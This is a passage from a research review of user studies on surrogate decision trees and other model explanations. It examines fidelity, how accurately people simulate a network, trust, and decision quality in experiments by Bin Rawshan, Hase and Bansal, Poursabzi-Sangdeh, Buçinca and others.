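If someone reads a surrogate as well as those participants read their trees (S = 0.77), and the surrogate's fidelity is 0.90, their agreement with the network must lie between 0.67 and 0.87. If the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, it will be about 0.72. That is lower than S, but higher than the share of people who got the right answer by working through a network directly, which was 60%. Under the same assumption, a surrogate as easy to read as those trees would need a fidelity of only about 0.68 to match that 60%. This is a good argument for surrogates,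 since most networks are far larger than the ones people worked through in that experiment.

Confalonieri and colleagues report that fidelity on loans averaged 92.7% for TREPAN and 92.6% for the modified version. On heart disease it averaged 89.2% and 88.2%. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, an earlier report of the experiment, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2020) called the small loss of fidelity "well worth it". The figures support that judgment for predicting the network on single cases. If readers' mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, expected agreement with the heart network rises from 0.79 with TREPAN to 0.84 with the modified version, because readers' accuracy in following the tree improves by much more than fidelity falls.

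For understanding how the network decides, the bargain is worse. The modified version relies on an ontology, a formal list of the concepts in a field that records which fall under which. Before choosing a test, it multiplies each feature's usual score by

log(number of concepts that fall under the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In the paper's small example, "loan applicant" covers two of the thirteen concepts, so a test on it would keep only 27% of its usual score. A more general concept would keep more. A feature missing from the ontology scores zero, so the tree can never use it.

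The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the modified trees could never test either, however much the network relied on them. The small modified tree in the paper tests gender first. Someone who read it perfectly would conclude that the network also tests gender first and ignores credit history, but the network may do neither. Rudin's warning about a surrogate that tests for race applies almost exactly, and neither a perfect reading score nor 93% fidelity would reveal the problem.

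This may also have made some of the true-or-false statements easier. To judge a statement that education affects the loan decision, participants only have to notice that education is missing from the tree. This can't explain the whole improvement, because participants also did better on single cases. Answers were scored against the tree, so a participant who answered that education had no effect would be marked correct even if the network rejected applicants for lacking a degree.

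Bastani and colleagues went further than most by comparing the correct answers to their questions with the original models. The diabetes model was a random forest, and the cart-pole controller came from value iteration, which works out the best action for each state from estimates of where each action leads and what reward it earns. Neither was a neural network. The researchers also extracted trees from several neural networks, but did not ask the students to read those.

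For questions about predictions, they took the forest's most common output over a whole group of patients. For questions about an intervention, such as quitting smoking, they changed that feature and checked whether the forest's average output fell. All four diabetes answers they checked for the tree held for the forest, as did three of the four for the rule list. In cart-pole, every answer matched for both the tree and the decision set.

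A difference of one question is too small to show that the tree describes the forest better than the list does. The checks are also lenient because they are about groups, not individual patients. If the forest puts 55% of patients over 50 at high risk, "high risk" counts as the right answer for the group, even though it is wrong for the other 45%.

On one question, 91% of students correctly identified which facts the tree still needed. The researchers did not check this question against the forest, and it may have no counterpart there, because a forest's many trees can each test different things. The study's most striking result therefore measures only how well students read the explanation.

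The same paper also shows how a tree can lead to a reliable discovery about the original model. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree gave a low risk of diabetes to those with a fungal nail infection or any of several other unrelated conditions. A physician suggested that such patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that lowered their risk. Bastani and colleagues then checked for the pattern the tree had suggested, and found it in both the data and the forest itself.

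As noted earlier, Qian and colleagues printed a pruned version of the Ms. Pac-Man tree but reported fidelity for the full one. Using the participants' scores as evidence about the network would first require measuring how often the pruned tree agrees with the network's actions.

### What makes a tree harder to read

People make more mistakes when they follow longer paths through a tree. Slack and colleagues counted the basic operations that a computer performs to run a model on an input. For a tree, a path of five tests takes 17 operations, and each further test adds three. As the count rose, participants took longer with trees, regressions and networks, but their accuracy clearly fell only with trees. The regressions and networks covered a narrower range of counts, which may have hidden a similar fall in accuracy.

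Some decline in accuracy on longer paths is unavoidable, because one wrong turn usually leads to the wrong leaf. A reader who gets 98% of tests right will correctly follow about 90% of five-test paths and 82% of ten-test paths.

The size of the whole tree matters as well. Confalonieri and colleagues combined two measures into one score for complexity:

U = α × n/5 + (1 − α) × b/25

Here n is the number of leaves, b is the total number of branches on all the paths from the top to a leaf, and α sets the balance between n and b. When α is one half, a complete tree of depth three scores 1.28 and one of depth four scores 2.88, so the extra level more than doubles the complexity.

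With more complex trees, participants made more mistakes, took longer, and rated the trees harder to understand. Complexity slowed them down more on statements about the whole tree than on single cases. This fits Lipton's distinction between a model's total size and the length of a single calculation. A bank that wants its staff to predict individual decisions should keep the paths short, while an auditor needs a tree with few tests overall.

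No single measure of size seems to work for every data set. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) objected to optimising easily counted proxies for interpretability, such as the number of operations. They ran user studies as part of the search for a model that was both accurate and interpretable. According to Slack and colleagues, the measure this search ended up optimising for decision trees varied with the data set, and might be the number of nodes for one and the average path length for another.

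Difficulty may also slow people down before it makes them less accurate. Slack and colleagues describe six studies by Lage and others in which 900 people worked with decision sets. More complex sets made them slower but not significantly less accurate. An experimenter who records only correct answers could miss this slowdown, which would matter to a loan officer with a hundred applications to review.

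A few very slow people can skew average times, though. On single cases, participants took an average of 43 seconds with the TREPAN trees and 24 seconds with the modified ones. The standard deviation for the TREPAN trees was 65 seconds, larger than the average, so a few people must have taken several minutes. Confalonieri and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and participants were still significantly faster with the modified trees.

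The choice of features can make a tree easier to read without making it smaller. The trees modified with an ontology were slightly less complex than TREPAN's, at 2.63 against 2.89 for loans and 3.46 against 3.56 for heart disease, but participants did better with them even after the analysis accounted for complexity. Confalonieri and colleagues attribute this to general concepts being more familiar, which is plausible. However, the ontology changed both which features appeared and how general they were, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

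There is less evidence about layout. Bastani and colleagues' questionnaire describes a rule list as a one-sided decision tree, so their comparison comes close to testing two shapes of the same kind of model. A reader has to rule out eight conditions to reach the end of the list, but needs only four tests to reach any leaf of a balanced tree with 15 tests. Shorter paths may explain part of the tree's advantage, but not the result for the patients with arthritis, where only three lines of the list mattered. None of the comparisons tested layout directly by showing people the same tree drawn in two ways.

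Making a tree easier to read usually means making it smaller, which tends to lower its fidelity. Suppose people read a small tree with 94% accuracy and a larger one with 87%, and the trees' fidelities are 85% and 90%. If readers' mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, they will match the network about 81% of the time with the small tree and 80% with the large one. An experiment that scored answers only against the tree would make the small tree look seven points better, although it improves readers' match with the network by only about one point.

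## Experiments that score answers against the network

A loan officer whose bank still runs the network needs to predict f(x), so the relevant score is G, agreement with the network. Few experiments with surrogate trees report G, and the clearest exception is the main experiment of Bin Rawshan and colleagues. People predicted a network's output correctly about three times in four with a small tree in view, and less than two times in three with it out of view. With the tree out of view, most of their attempts to change the network's answer about a wine also failed.

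### Predicting the network with a tree in view

The experiment used two public data sets, each cut down to six attributes per case. One network sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous and was right on 78.2% of test cases. The other sorted wines into high and low quality and was right on 85.0%. Participants saw only the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder to answer from knowledge of mushrooms or wine.

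The experimenters put each person in one of three groups. The first group saw a surrogate tree of depth two or three. The second saw a linear surrogate, which outputs Type 2 if a weighted sum of the attributes is positive. The third saw one or the other, picked at random on each trial.

In the first session, participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases and learned its actual output after each one. They could see the explanation for only some of the cases. The experimenters chose the cases so that the network gave each answer half the time and each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them. Guessing would therefore score about 50%, and following the tree perfectly would score 90%.

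People matched the network on 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines with the tree in view, and on 63.9% of each with it out of view. On mushrooms, their match rate was 72% of the way from guessing to reading the tree perfectly when the tree was in view, and 35% of the way when it was not. Results for trees of depth three did not differ significantly from those for trees of depth two.

These scores come only from people who passed a short comprehension test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited participants online and excluded the 300 who failed, 47% of everyone they screened, which left 340. Some of the excluded people may have been careless. But if they had all stayed in and guessed, and each group had lost the same share of people to the test, the 78.7% would have been about 65%. The test also asked whether the tree always matches the network, so the people who passed had at least read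 a warning that it does not.

People who saw weights matched the network about as often from memory as with the weights in view. On wine, the weights group matched it 72.3% of the time from memory, compared with 63.9% for the tree group. On mushrooms with the explanation in view, the tree group did better, at 78.7% compared with 65.6% for the weights group.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the trees succeeded on mushrooms because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves than the wine tree and because the mushroom data were less linear. Non-linear data usually hurt a linear surrogate by lowering its fidelity, but the experimenters had set the fidelity of both surrogates to 90%, so a perfect reader of either would have scored the same. If non-linearity mattered, it must have made the weights harder to use or the network harder to learn from feedback.

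### How people traced and misremembered the tree

The experimenters had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud while doing the same kind of task. The students followed the tree's tests from the top when they could see it and tried to do the same from memory when they couldn't. One student, working from memory, recalled that the first test was whether alcohol was above 11 and went left. The student then recalled a threshold of 0.33 for vinegar taint and a second alcohol test with a threshold of 9.8, and answered "Type 2".

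That answer used three attributes, three thresholds and the order of the tests, and it covers only one path. A complete tree of depth three has seven attributes, seven thresholds and eight answers to remember, so it is not surprising that students got lost. One could not always recall which attribute came next, and the student mentioned at the start compared a value with the wrong threshold.

The weights were easier to remember because people did not need the exact numbers. Many students remembered only which attributes counted towards which type, and judged from the bars on the screen whether each value was high or low. One student reasoned that high alcohol with low vinegar taint and low pH meant Type 2. Forgetting one weight changes such a judgment slightly, but a reader who forgets the first test in a tree can end up in the wrong half of the tree.

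For a bank, this suggests keeping the tree on the officers' screens instead of teaching it to them once. It also means a study's result depends heavily on whether participants can look at the tree during the test.

### What 78.7% leaves open about reading

Bin Rawshan and colleagues did not report how often participants matched the tree. With F at 0.90 and G at 0.787, the inequality puts that rate between 68.7% and 88.7%.

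At the upper end, participants would have agreed with the tree on 88.7% of cases, reading it well and following it into every one of its errors about the network. At the lower end, they would have agreed with it on 68.7% of cases and departed from it every time it was wrong. Training in reading trees could help participants at the lower end a great deal, if they could still spot the tree's errors, but would help those at the upper end much less.

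If people's mistakes in following the tree were independent of the tree's own errors, their answers would match the tree's about 86% of the time on mushrooms and 81% on wine. Both rates are plausible, falling between the 77% for Slack and colleagues' online participants and the 87% to 94% for Confalonieri and colleagues' better-educated ones. But the mushroom and wine participants learned the network's answer after every case, so some may have noticed where the tree was wrong, and their mistakes would then not be independent of its errors.

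The experimenters could settle this from their own data. Each participant saw about four cases where the tree and the network differed. If a third of the 340 participants were in the tree group, that group gave roughly 450 answers on such cases. A person who follows the tree gets these cases wrong, while a person who has learned something about the network from the feedback may get them right. Reporting the score on these answers separately would show exactly how often participants agreed with the tree and how much they knew beyond it.

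### Fidelity set by the choice of cases

Choosing the test cases to get a fidelity of 90% tells the experimenters the fidelity on exactly the items that people answered, which is unknown in many studies. It also lets them compare tree surrogates with weight-based ones at equal fidelity.

The drawback is that the 90% fidelity applies only to the wines chosen for the test. Suppose a tree agrees with its network on only 75% of ordinary wines. In 40 wines picked at random, the two would disagree on about ten. An experimenter who wants 90% fidelity would include four such wines and 36 on which they agree. Someone who follows the tree perfectly would then score 90% in the experiment but 75% in use. For participants like those in the mushroom task, a score of 78.7% in the experiment would become about 68% in use, assuming their mistakes in following the tree are independent of whether the tree agrees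 with the network.

Making the two surrogates equally faithful also removes a difference that would matter in practice. If the mushroom data are not very linear, a tree may copy the mushroom network better than a set of weights. The experiment would then understate how much better off people are with the tree. It could likewise overstate the tree's advantage on the wine data. The results therefore show only how well people use equally faithful trees and weights.

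Experiments can also vary the quality of the explanation on purpose. Baer and colleagues asked participants to predict a simulated classifier's output from highlighted stretches of a curve, and moved the highlight so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place. Average scores were 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop from 85% to 70% overlap was significant, but the drop from 70% to 55% was not, because almost everyone was already scoring close to chance at 70%. No participant in the two lowest groups scored above 75%.

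Lower fidelity should reduce scores less sharply than lower overlap does, since people who follow a tree with 70% fidelity can still score 70%. But people who get feedback might give up on a tree after seeing it fail several times, and their scores could then fall faster than fidelity does. Testing this requires more than one level of fidelity. An experiment could give different groups the same tree, with test cases on which it matches the network 95%, 85% or 75% of the time.

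### Changing the network's answer

In the second session, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave participants another 40 cases with the network's output for each, and asked them to change one attribute just enough to make the network give the other answer. Participants got no feedback this time. On wine, people who had seen trees succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for people who had seen weights. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

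Some of the failures probably came from the shortcuts the students described while thinking aloud. Some students always moved the attribute in the top test across its threshold. This shortcut is easy to remember, but it only moves the case to the other side of the tree, where the answer may be the same. In the bank's tree from the beginning, an applicant with an income of $52,000 and low debt gets "approve". If the income is cut to $39,000, the tree checks savings, and an applicant with $6,000 in savings still gets "approve".

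Other students changed the last attribute on the path. For the same applicant, that means raising debt from 20% of income to 31%, which does change the tree's answer. This approach usually worked in the students' trees too, because two leaves under the same test mostly had opposite answers. A third habit was to repeat a change from an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one.

An edit that changes the tree's output may not change the network's. In simulations from a cognitive model fitted to participants' answers, edits across a threshold in the wine tree changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. Edits calculated from the weights changed the surrogate's output 57% of the time and the network's 47% of the time. The tree edits therefore score slightly higher against the surrogate but much lower against the network. A count from the participants'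 own edits would be better evidence than these simulations, and would only require running the tree on every wine they changed.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues concluded that the surrogates' boundaries differ substantially from the network's, which would explain why their simulated participants did better with larger edits. A further hint is that real participants in the tree group made smaller changes than those in the weights group, probably because they remembered exact thresholds and stopped just beyond them. For example, someone who saw a threshold of 11 for alcohol might change the value to 11.1.

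The tree's 90% fidelity was measured on the wines before the edits, so it did not ensure that the tree would match the network on the edited wines. If every edit had changed the tree's answer, a success rate of 26.8% would mean the tree matched the network on only 17% to 37% of the edited wines. Many edits no doubt failed to change the tree's answer too, so the actual match rate was probably higher, but it must have been well below 90% if people used the tree with any skill.

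A different experiment suggests that people can overcome the boundary problem if they can edit the input and see how the network responds. Arora and colleagues asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its classification of a review as genuine or fake. One classifier was BERT, a large neural network for text. Participants saw the network's confidence change as they typed. None of the explanations clearly helped people predict BERT's answers, but people who had studied the weights of a linear surrogate of BERT lowered BERT's confidence significantly more than people who had seen no explanation.

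In that task, a surrogate only has to show which way to edit the input. Where it puts its boundary does not matter much, because the person can keep editing until the network's output changes. An officer who can run edited applications through the bank's network can do the same, but an applicant who has only a printed tree cannot test edits, like the wine participants.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

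An officer can reasonably look at a tree while predicting, because one tree covers every applicant. Many other explanations apply to a single case and contain its answer. LIME, for example, fits a linear surrogate around one input and displays the predicted output. Hase and Bansal argued that showing such an explanation during a prediction test reveals the answer, and they designed an experiment that avoids this.

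Thirty-two students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics took part. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In forward simulation, a student first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, put them away, and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measures how much the explanations helped.

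In counterfactual simulation, students also predicted the output for each edited case twice. The second time, they could see an explanation of the original output, which did not reveal the output for the edited case.

Before seeing explanations, students averaged 62.7% on the reviews and 70.7% on the income data. The table gives the change afterwards in percentage points, with both tasks combined.

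| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchors (if-then rules for single cases) | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Prototypes (similar known cases) | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Steps to a case with the opposite output | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only the first figure is statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by task instead, prototypes helped significantly in counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points, and nothing helped significantly in forward simulation. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. If-then rules may still be useful. Their effect on the income data could be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14, a range too wide to show whether they help.

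Anchors rules also don't cover every input. For one positive review, the rule was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help people predict the new output. A surrogate tree does not have this weakness because it gives an answer for every input, though that answer may be wrong.

Hase and Bansal credit any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. This claim is slightly too strong, because by then the students had also practised on the same questions, and in forward simulation they had studied the examples twice. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much practice contributes. Practice probably contributed little, since several of the explanations produced no improvement.

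Some students complained that they could not remember what they had learned when they had to use it, much like the people who had to recall a tree. Arora and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by following every two training examples with one test example, but memory may still have been a problem. With one simple text classifier, people who could see the weights of individual words during training reversed its answer in 36.7% of training examples, against 8.2% for people who could not. In the test, when neither group could see the weights, the rates were 16.0% for the first group and 15.0% for the second.

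### Other tests of rules and trees

Later studies disagree about how well if-then rules work. *MaNtLE* (2023) reused Hase and Bansal's procedure on models trained on the same kind of income data. After people read Anchors rules, their predictions improved in 19% of cases and got worse in 31%. With LIME, the one method that had clearly helped in their study, predictions improved in 15% of cases and got worse in 38%. Counting only the improvements would have made both methods look helpful. With plain-sentence explanations written by the paper's own system, predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19%.

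In *ReX* (2022), people predicted a text network's output on ten new sentences and could answer "I don't know." With ordinary Anchors rules, they made predictions for 43.9% of the sentences, and 48.3% of those predictions were correct. With rules that also covered the position and order of words, they made predictions for 68.8% of the sentences, and 87.3% of those were correct. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 21% of all sentences predicted correctly with the ordinary rules and 60% with the extended ones. Hase and Bansal had required an answer to every question because a very narrow rule can look accurate if people answer only where it applies.

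In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled decision trees from agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. For each action, a language model turned the tree's path into a short explanation, which people saw instead of the tree. The 29 participants, all university students, predicted the agent's next action, first without help and then with an explanation.

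The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, and about 18 times as high as with a plain list of the tests on the path. If the two ratios are comparable, people predicted less accurately with the plain list than with no explanation. This may be because the path explains the agent's current action, while the question was about its next one. To answer it, a reader has to work out what the agent is trying to do, which the language model had already done. However, the agents seem to have followed hand-written rules, so the study does not show that the method helps people predict a network.

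### Learning the network without the tree

People can predict a network's answers without any explanation if they know the subject or have seen enough of its answers. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 465 people on predicting an image classifier's output. When the choice was between otters and beavers, a baseline group without explanations scored 84.4% in the first session and 92.2% in the third. Most people can tell an otter from a beaver, and the classifier presumably can too, so their answers would often match. The scores probably rose because people had studied more of the classifier's answers.

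People who saw explanations from an established method called ACE went from 80.4% to 90.5% on the same images. Comparison with the baseline group suggests that the explanations were useless or slightly harmful, although the gain alone would have looked like a striking success for ACE.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep participants' prior knowledge from affecting the results. Hase and Bansal balanced cases the network got right with cases it got wrong, but this meant the network was wrong far more often in the test than usual. Arora and colleagues chose a task people are bad at, detecting fake reviews, which humans spot only about 60% of the time. Baer and colleagues invented their data, so participants could not know anything about it beforehand. Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the meaning of the labels but kept attribute names such as alcohol, so a participant who knows wine might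 work out from the feedback which type is the good one.

A study can also score the same responses against both the true label and the network's output. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) showed 33 people explanations for four possible species of a bird and asked them to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people picked the true species 40.4% of the time and the classifier's choice 38.4% of the time. With ProtoViT, which compares parts of the photo with stored examples, the figures were 39.4% and 46.5%. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on the first measure and well below ProtoViT on the second, but with 99 answers per method, these differences are uncertain. Nobody had asked the participants to predict the classifier's choice.

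Feedback is harder to remove than prior knowledge, because people often need some examples to understand the task. The alternative is to measure its effect with four groups:

| Tree | Feedback | What can lift scores above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Prior knowledge |
| No | Yes | Prior knowledge and learning from the network's answers |
| Yes | No | Prior knowledge and the tree |
| Yes | Yes | All three |

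The difference between the last group and the second measures how much the tree helps people who also get feedback. Every participant in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment was in the last group or its equivalent with weights. The trials with the explanation out of view cannot replace the second group, because those participants had seen the tree on other trials and could remember parts of it. The gain of 11 to 15 points from having the tree in view therefore measures the benefit of seeing a tree over recalling it. The benefit over never having had one could be larger or smaller.

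The 63.9% that people scored from memory could be entirely due to feedback. After twenty wines, a participant might have noticed that strong ones are usually Type 2, and that alone could beat guessing. Results from other tasks vary too much to show how well people would do here with feedback alone. Arora and colleagues' participants without explanations matched BERT only 57.1% of the time despite regular feedback, while Geng and colleagues' baseline group exceeded 90%.

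A fifth group could receive a tree extracted from a different network, with the same attributes and the same depth. Any tree may make people pay closer attention to the attributes or answer more consistently, and this group would show how much of the improvement comes from those effects. If the content of the right tree is what helps people predict the network, this group should score worse than people who have that tree.

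## Experiments on trust and on decisions made with the explanation

A loan officer who can already see the network's output needs to decide whether to accept it, rather than predict it. The relevant score is therefore how often the officer's final decision matches the true label y. Trust helps if it is warranted, meaning that people rely on the network more where it is more likely to be right.

Experiments have found that people can simulate a model well and still follow it when it makes large mistakes. They have also found that trust in a model can rise or fall without any change to the model. Of the five most relevant experiments, only two used decision trees, and neither measured how much a tree differed from a network.

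### Trust and the depth of the tree

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, asked 57 psychology students to sort wines into two types. They started from a public data set, dropped one of its three types of wine, which left 130 wines, and kept the seven most informative of the thirteen attributes. They told the students that an AI had learned to predict each wine's region almost perfectly, and asked them to try to do as well. Each student had either no tree or a decision tree of depth one, two or three.

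Everyone first sorted 60 wines and saw the correct answer after each one. They then sorted 60 without feedback, and the students who had a tree could still see it. Those students finished with another round without the tree or feedback.

Students with a tree had similar accuracy at all three depths and were much more accurate than students without one. Their accuracy was highest in the second round and fell significantly once the tree was gone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trees help people learn even after the tree is removed. But the students without a tree stopped after two rounds. By the last round the others had practised on twice as many wines, which may explain part of any remaining advantage.

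Students took about three times as long to decide with a tree of depth three as with a tree of depth one, but they were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were already too high to rise much. It may also be that one test sorts these wines nearly as well as several do, or that the deeper trees gave better answers but students misread them more often. The accuracy scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

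The "correct" answers appear to have been the labels in the data set. Zhang and colleagues varied the trees' depth to vary their fidelity, but they describe no network and report no fidelity for any tree. If the AI existed and was nearly perfect, scoring against its outputs would give nearly the same result as scoring against the labels. But if the trees were trained on the labels, they were not surrogates. The experiment is good evidence that a small tree helps people sort wine, but very weak evidence about the effects of fidelity.

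The students also rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 9. Trust rose with the depth of the tree, and students with no tree generally trusted the AI more than students with trees of depth one or two. Every group had heard the same description of the same AI, so these differences can't all be warranted. A student who sees a tree with a single test may wrongly conclude that the AI uses a single test. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people who have worked hard at a deep tree don't want to believe the system is untrustworthy. With about fourteen students in each group, the comparison with the no-tree group is uncertain.

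Students who trusted the tree more also tended to trust the AI more, and the correlation rose from 0.46 before the first round to 0.74 after the second. An officer could likewise trust or distrust a network because of how detailed its surrogate is, regardless of how good the network is. Students with deeper trees also gave higher ratings of understanding, but they sorted the wines no better.

### What readers think a tree tells them

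In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Of 200 people recruited online, half saw explanations of a decision tree that predicted disease risk, and half saw explanations of a logistic regression. The tree was the model itself rather than a surrogate, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader.

Each participant saw four explanations of the model: a picture of the whole model, a chart of each feature's importance, a plot of how the output changed with two features, and a sentence saying what change would produce a different output. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

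One statement that people could judge from the picture of the tree was that raising a certain person's blood pressure to 130 would change the result from low to high risk. This is counterfactual simulation in which the change to the input is given. Across both models, people judged such statements correctly 50% of the time when they could see the whole model, compared with 85% for the plot of two features. The 50% is well below the 77% that Slack and colleagues found for trees, though participants in Slack's study had only two answers to choose from.

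People were much worse at noticing that a statement went beyond the explanation. Even with the explanation that did best on this measure, only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". People who saw explanations of the tree did significantly worse than those who saw explanations of the regression. Among people shown the picture of the whole model, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

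For the picture of the tree, the statement that claimed too much was that blood pressure had the most impact on this person's prediction. Xuan and colleagues found that readers tend to treat the feature at the top of a tree as the most important, even though it may not be. But the question seems unfair to the participants, because a complete tree shows fully how the model reaches its output, and "most impact" has several meanings. Raising this person's blood pressure to 130 changed the result, while raising their body mass index to 38 did not, so a careful reader could reasonably have answered "true".

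A surrogate tree has more serious gaps than a tree that is itself the model. The bank's tree, for example, doesn't show whether the network uses missed payments. Readers who overinterpret a tree that is the model will probably also overinterpret one that only approximates the model. Xuan and colleagues leave the study of black-box models with imperfect explanations to future work.

People are sometimes more confident when they are right. Tomczyk and colleagues asked people to choose a bird's species and rate their confidence on a four-point scale. With an explanation method called IsoPartFormer, confidence averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. However, a correct answer seems to mean the true species rather than the classifier's prediction, so the difference does not show that people knew when they could predict the classifier.

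### Fidelity and trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured fidelity, but their explanations were highlighted words, not trees. Their three classifiers labelled tweets as offensive or inoffensive, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. The least accurate was a network trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that most influenced the classifier, some saw them on four random words, and some saw no highlights.

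To check fidelity, the researchers ran each classifier on the highlighted words alone and compared its output with its output for the full tweet. The two matched at least 97% of the time when the highlighted words were the influential ones, and 72% to 77% of the time when they were random. This measure serves a similar purpose to a tree's fidelity, but it compares the classifier with itself.

Papenmeier and colleagues analysed answers from 286 people, who labelled 15 tweets unaided and then labelled them again with the classifier's answers shown. The table gives the results for the most accurate classifier. The last two columns give the share of opportunities on which people switched to the classifier's answer.

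| Highlighted words | Average trust rating | Switched when the classifier was right | Switched when the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |

People who saw faithful highlights reported less trust than people who saw none, but they were six times as likely to abandon a right answer for the classifier's wrong one. This suggests that a faithful explanation doesn't necessarily protect people from a model's mistakes. The result rests on few answers, because each person usually saw one error by this classifier and each group had about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues themselves call this measure of trust ambiguous and say that it needs validation.

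The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. Trust ratings ranged from 2.7 to 3.0 for the best classifier, 2.2 to 2.6 for the middle one, and 1.9 to 2.0 for the worst. With the middle classifier, random highlights lowered trust significantly, but faithful ones did not.

Participants also rated the worst classifier as less predictable than the best, although the two were equally predictable because they always gave opposite answers. Anyone who noticed this could have predicted the worst classifier by reversing their own judgement. Asking people whether they can predict a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can.

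In an experiment closer to surrogate trees, Lakkaraju and Bastani hid the unfairness of a black-box model by approximating it with a simple model that looked fair, according to Xuan and colleagues. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants trusted the biased model almost ten times as much with these misleading explanations as with truthful ones. Someone who read such a surrogate perfectly would trust the biased model more as a result.

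### Easier to simulate, harder to correct

The largest test of whether simulation improves decisions used linear regressions, which add or subtract a fixed amount for each unit of a feature. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some people could see the amount for each feature, while others saw only the prediction. The two models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment in the test, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented them.

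In the first experiment, people guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows their average errors on ten ordinary apartments.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in estimating the actual price |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, amounts visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, amounts hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
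| Eight features, amounts hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| Eight features, amounts visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |

People simulated the visible two-feature model far better than any other, but estimated prices no better with it than with the hidden models. Showing the amounts did not help people simulate the eight-feature model. People without a model were off by $331,000 on average. Those with one did better, but would have done better still by copying its predictions.

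One apartment in the experiments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see such amounts stayed closer to this price than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, their estimates for this apartment averaged $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for people who saw only the prediction. When a message warned that the apartment was unusual, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

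Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a screen full of numbers kept people from noticing the strange layout. In the first two experiments, simulating the model more accurately may also have led to worse estimates. People who could work out the model's inflated price probably anchored on it. People who could not see the amounts wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed a lower price and anchored on that. Anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction.

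In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the effect did not appear. A bank could do the same by having officers record their own decisions before looking at the network's output or the tree. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar result by Green and Chen, whose participants made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer first.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that trees might give different results. A tree may overload people less, because they only have to work through the tests on one path for each case. But a loan officer who is busy comparing income and debt with thresholds could still overlook three missed payments.

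### Prediction tests as a stand-in for decisions

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether evaluating explanations with a prediction task gives the same result as evaluating them with a decision task. They used a simulated AI that judged from a photograph whether a plate of food exceeded a certain share of fat, and that was wrong about a quarter of the plates. They tested two kinds of explanation, neither of which was a tree. One showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

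In the prediction task, 183 people saw a plate of food, its true fat content and an explanation, which was either a set of similar plates or a list of ingredients. They predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the decision task, a separate group of 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and made their own judgement. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates, but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. The prediction task did not show this difference, as people correctly predicted about 40% of the AI's wrong answers with either explanation.

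Trust ratings also reversed between the two tasks. People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar plates. People who made decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, although they caught fewer of its errors with those explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

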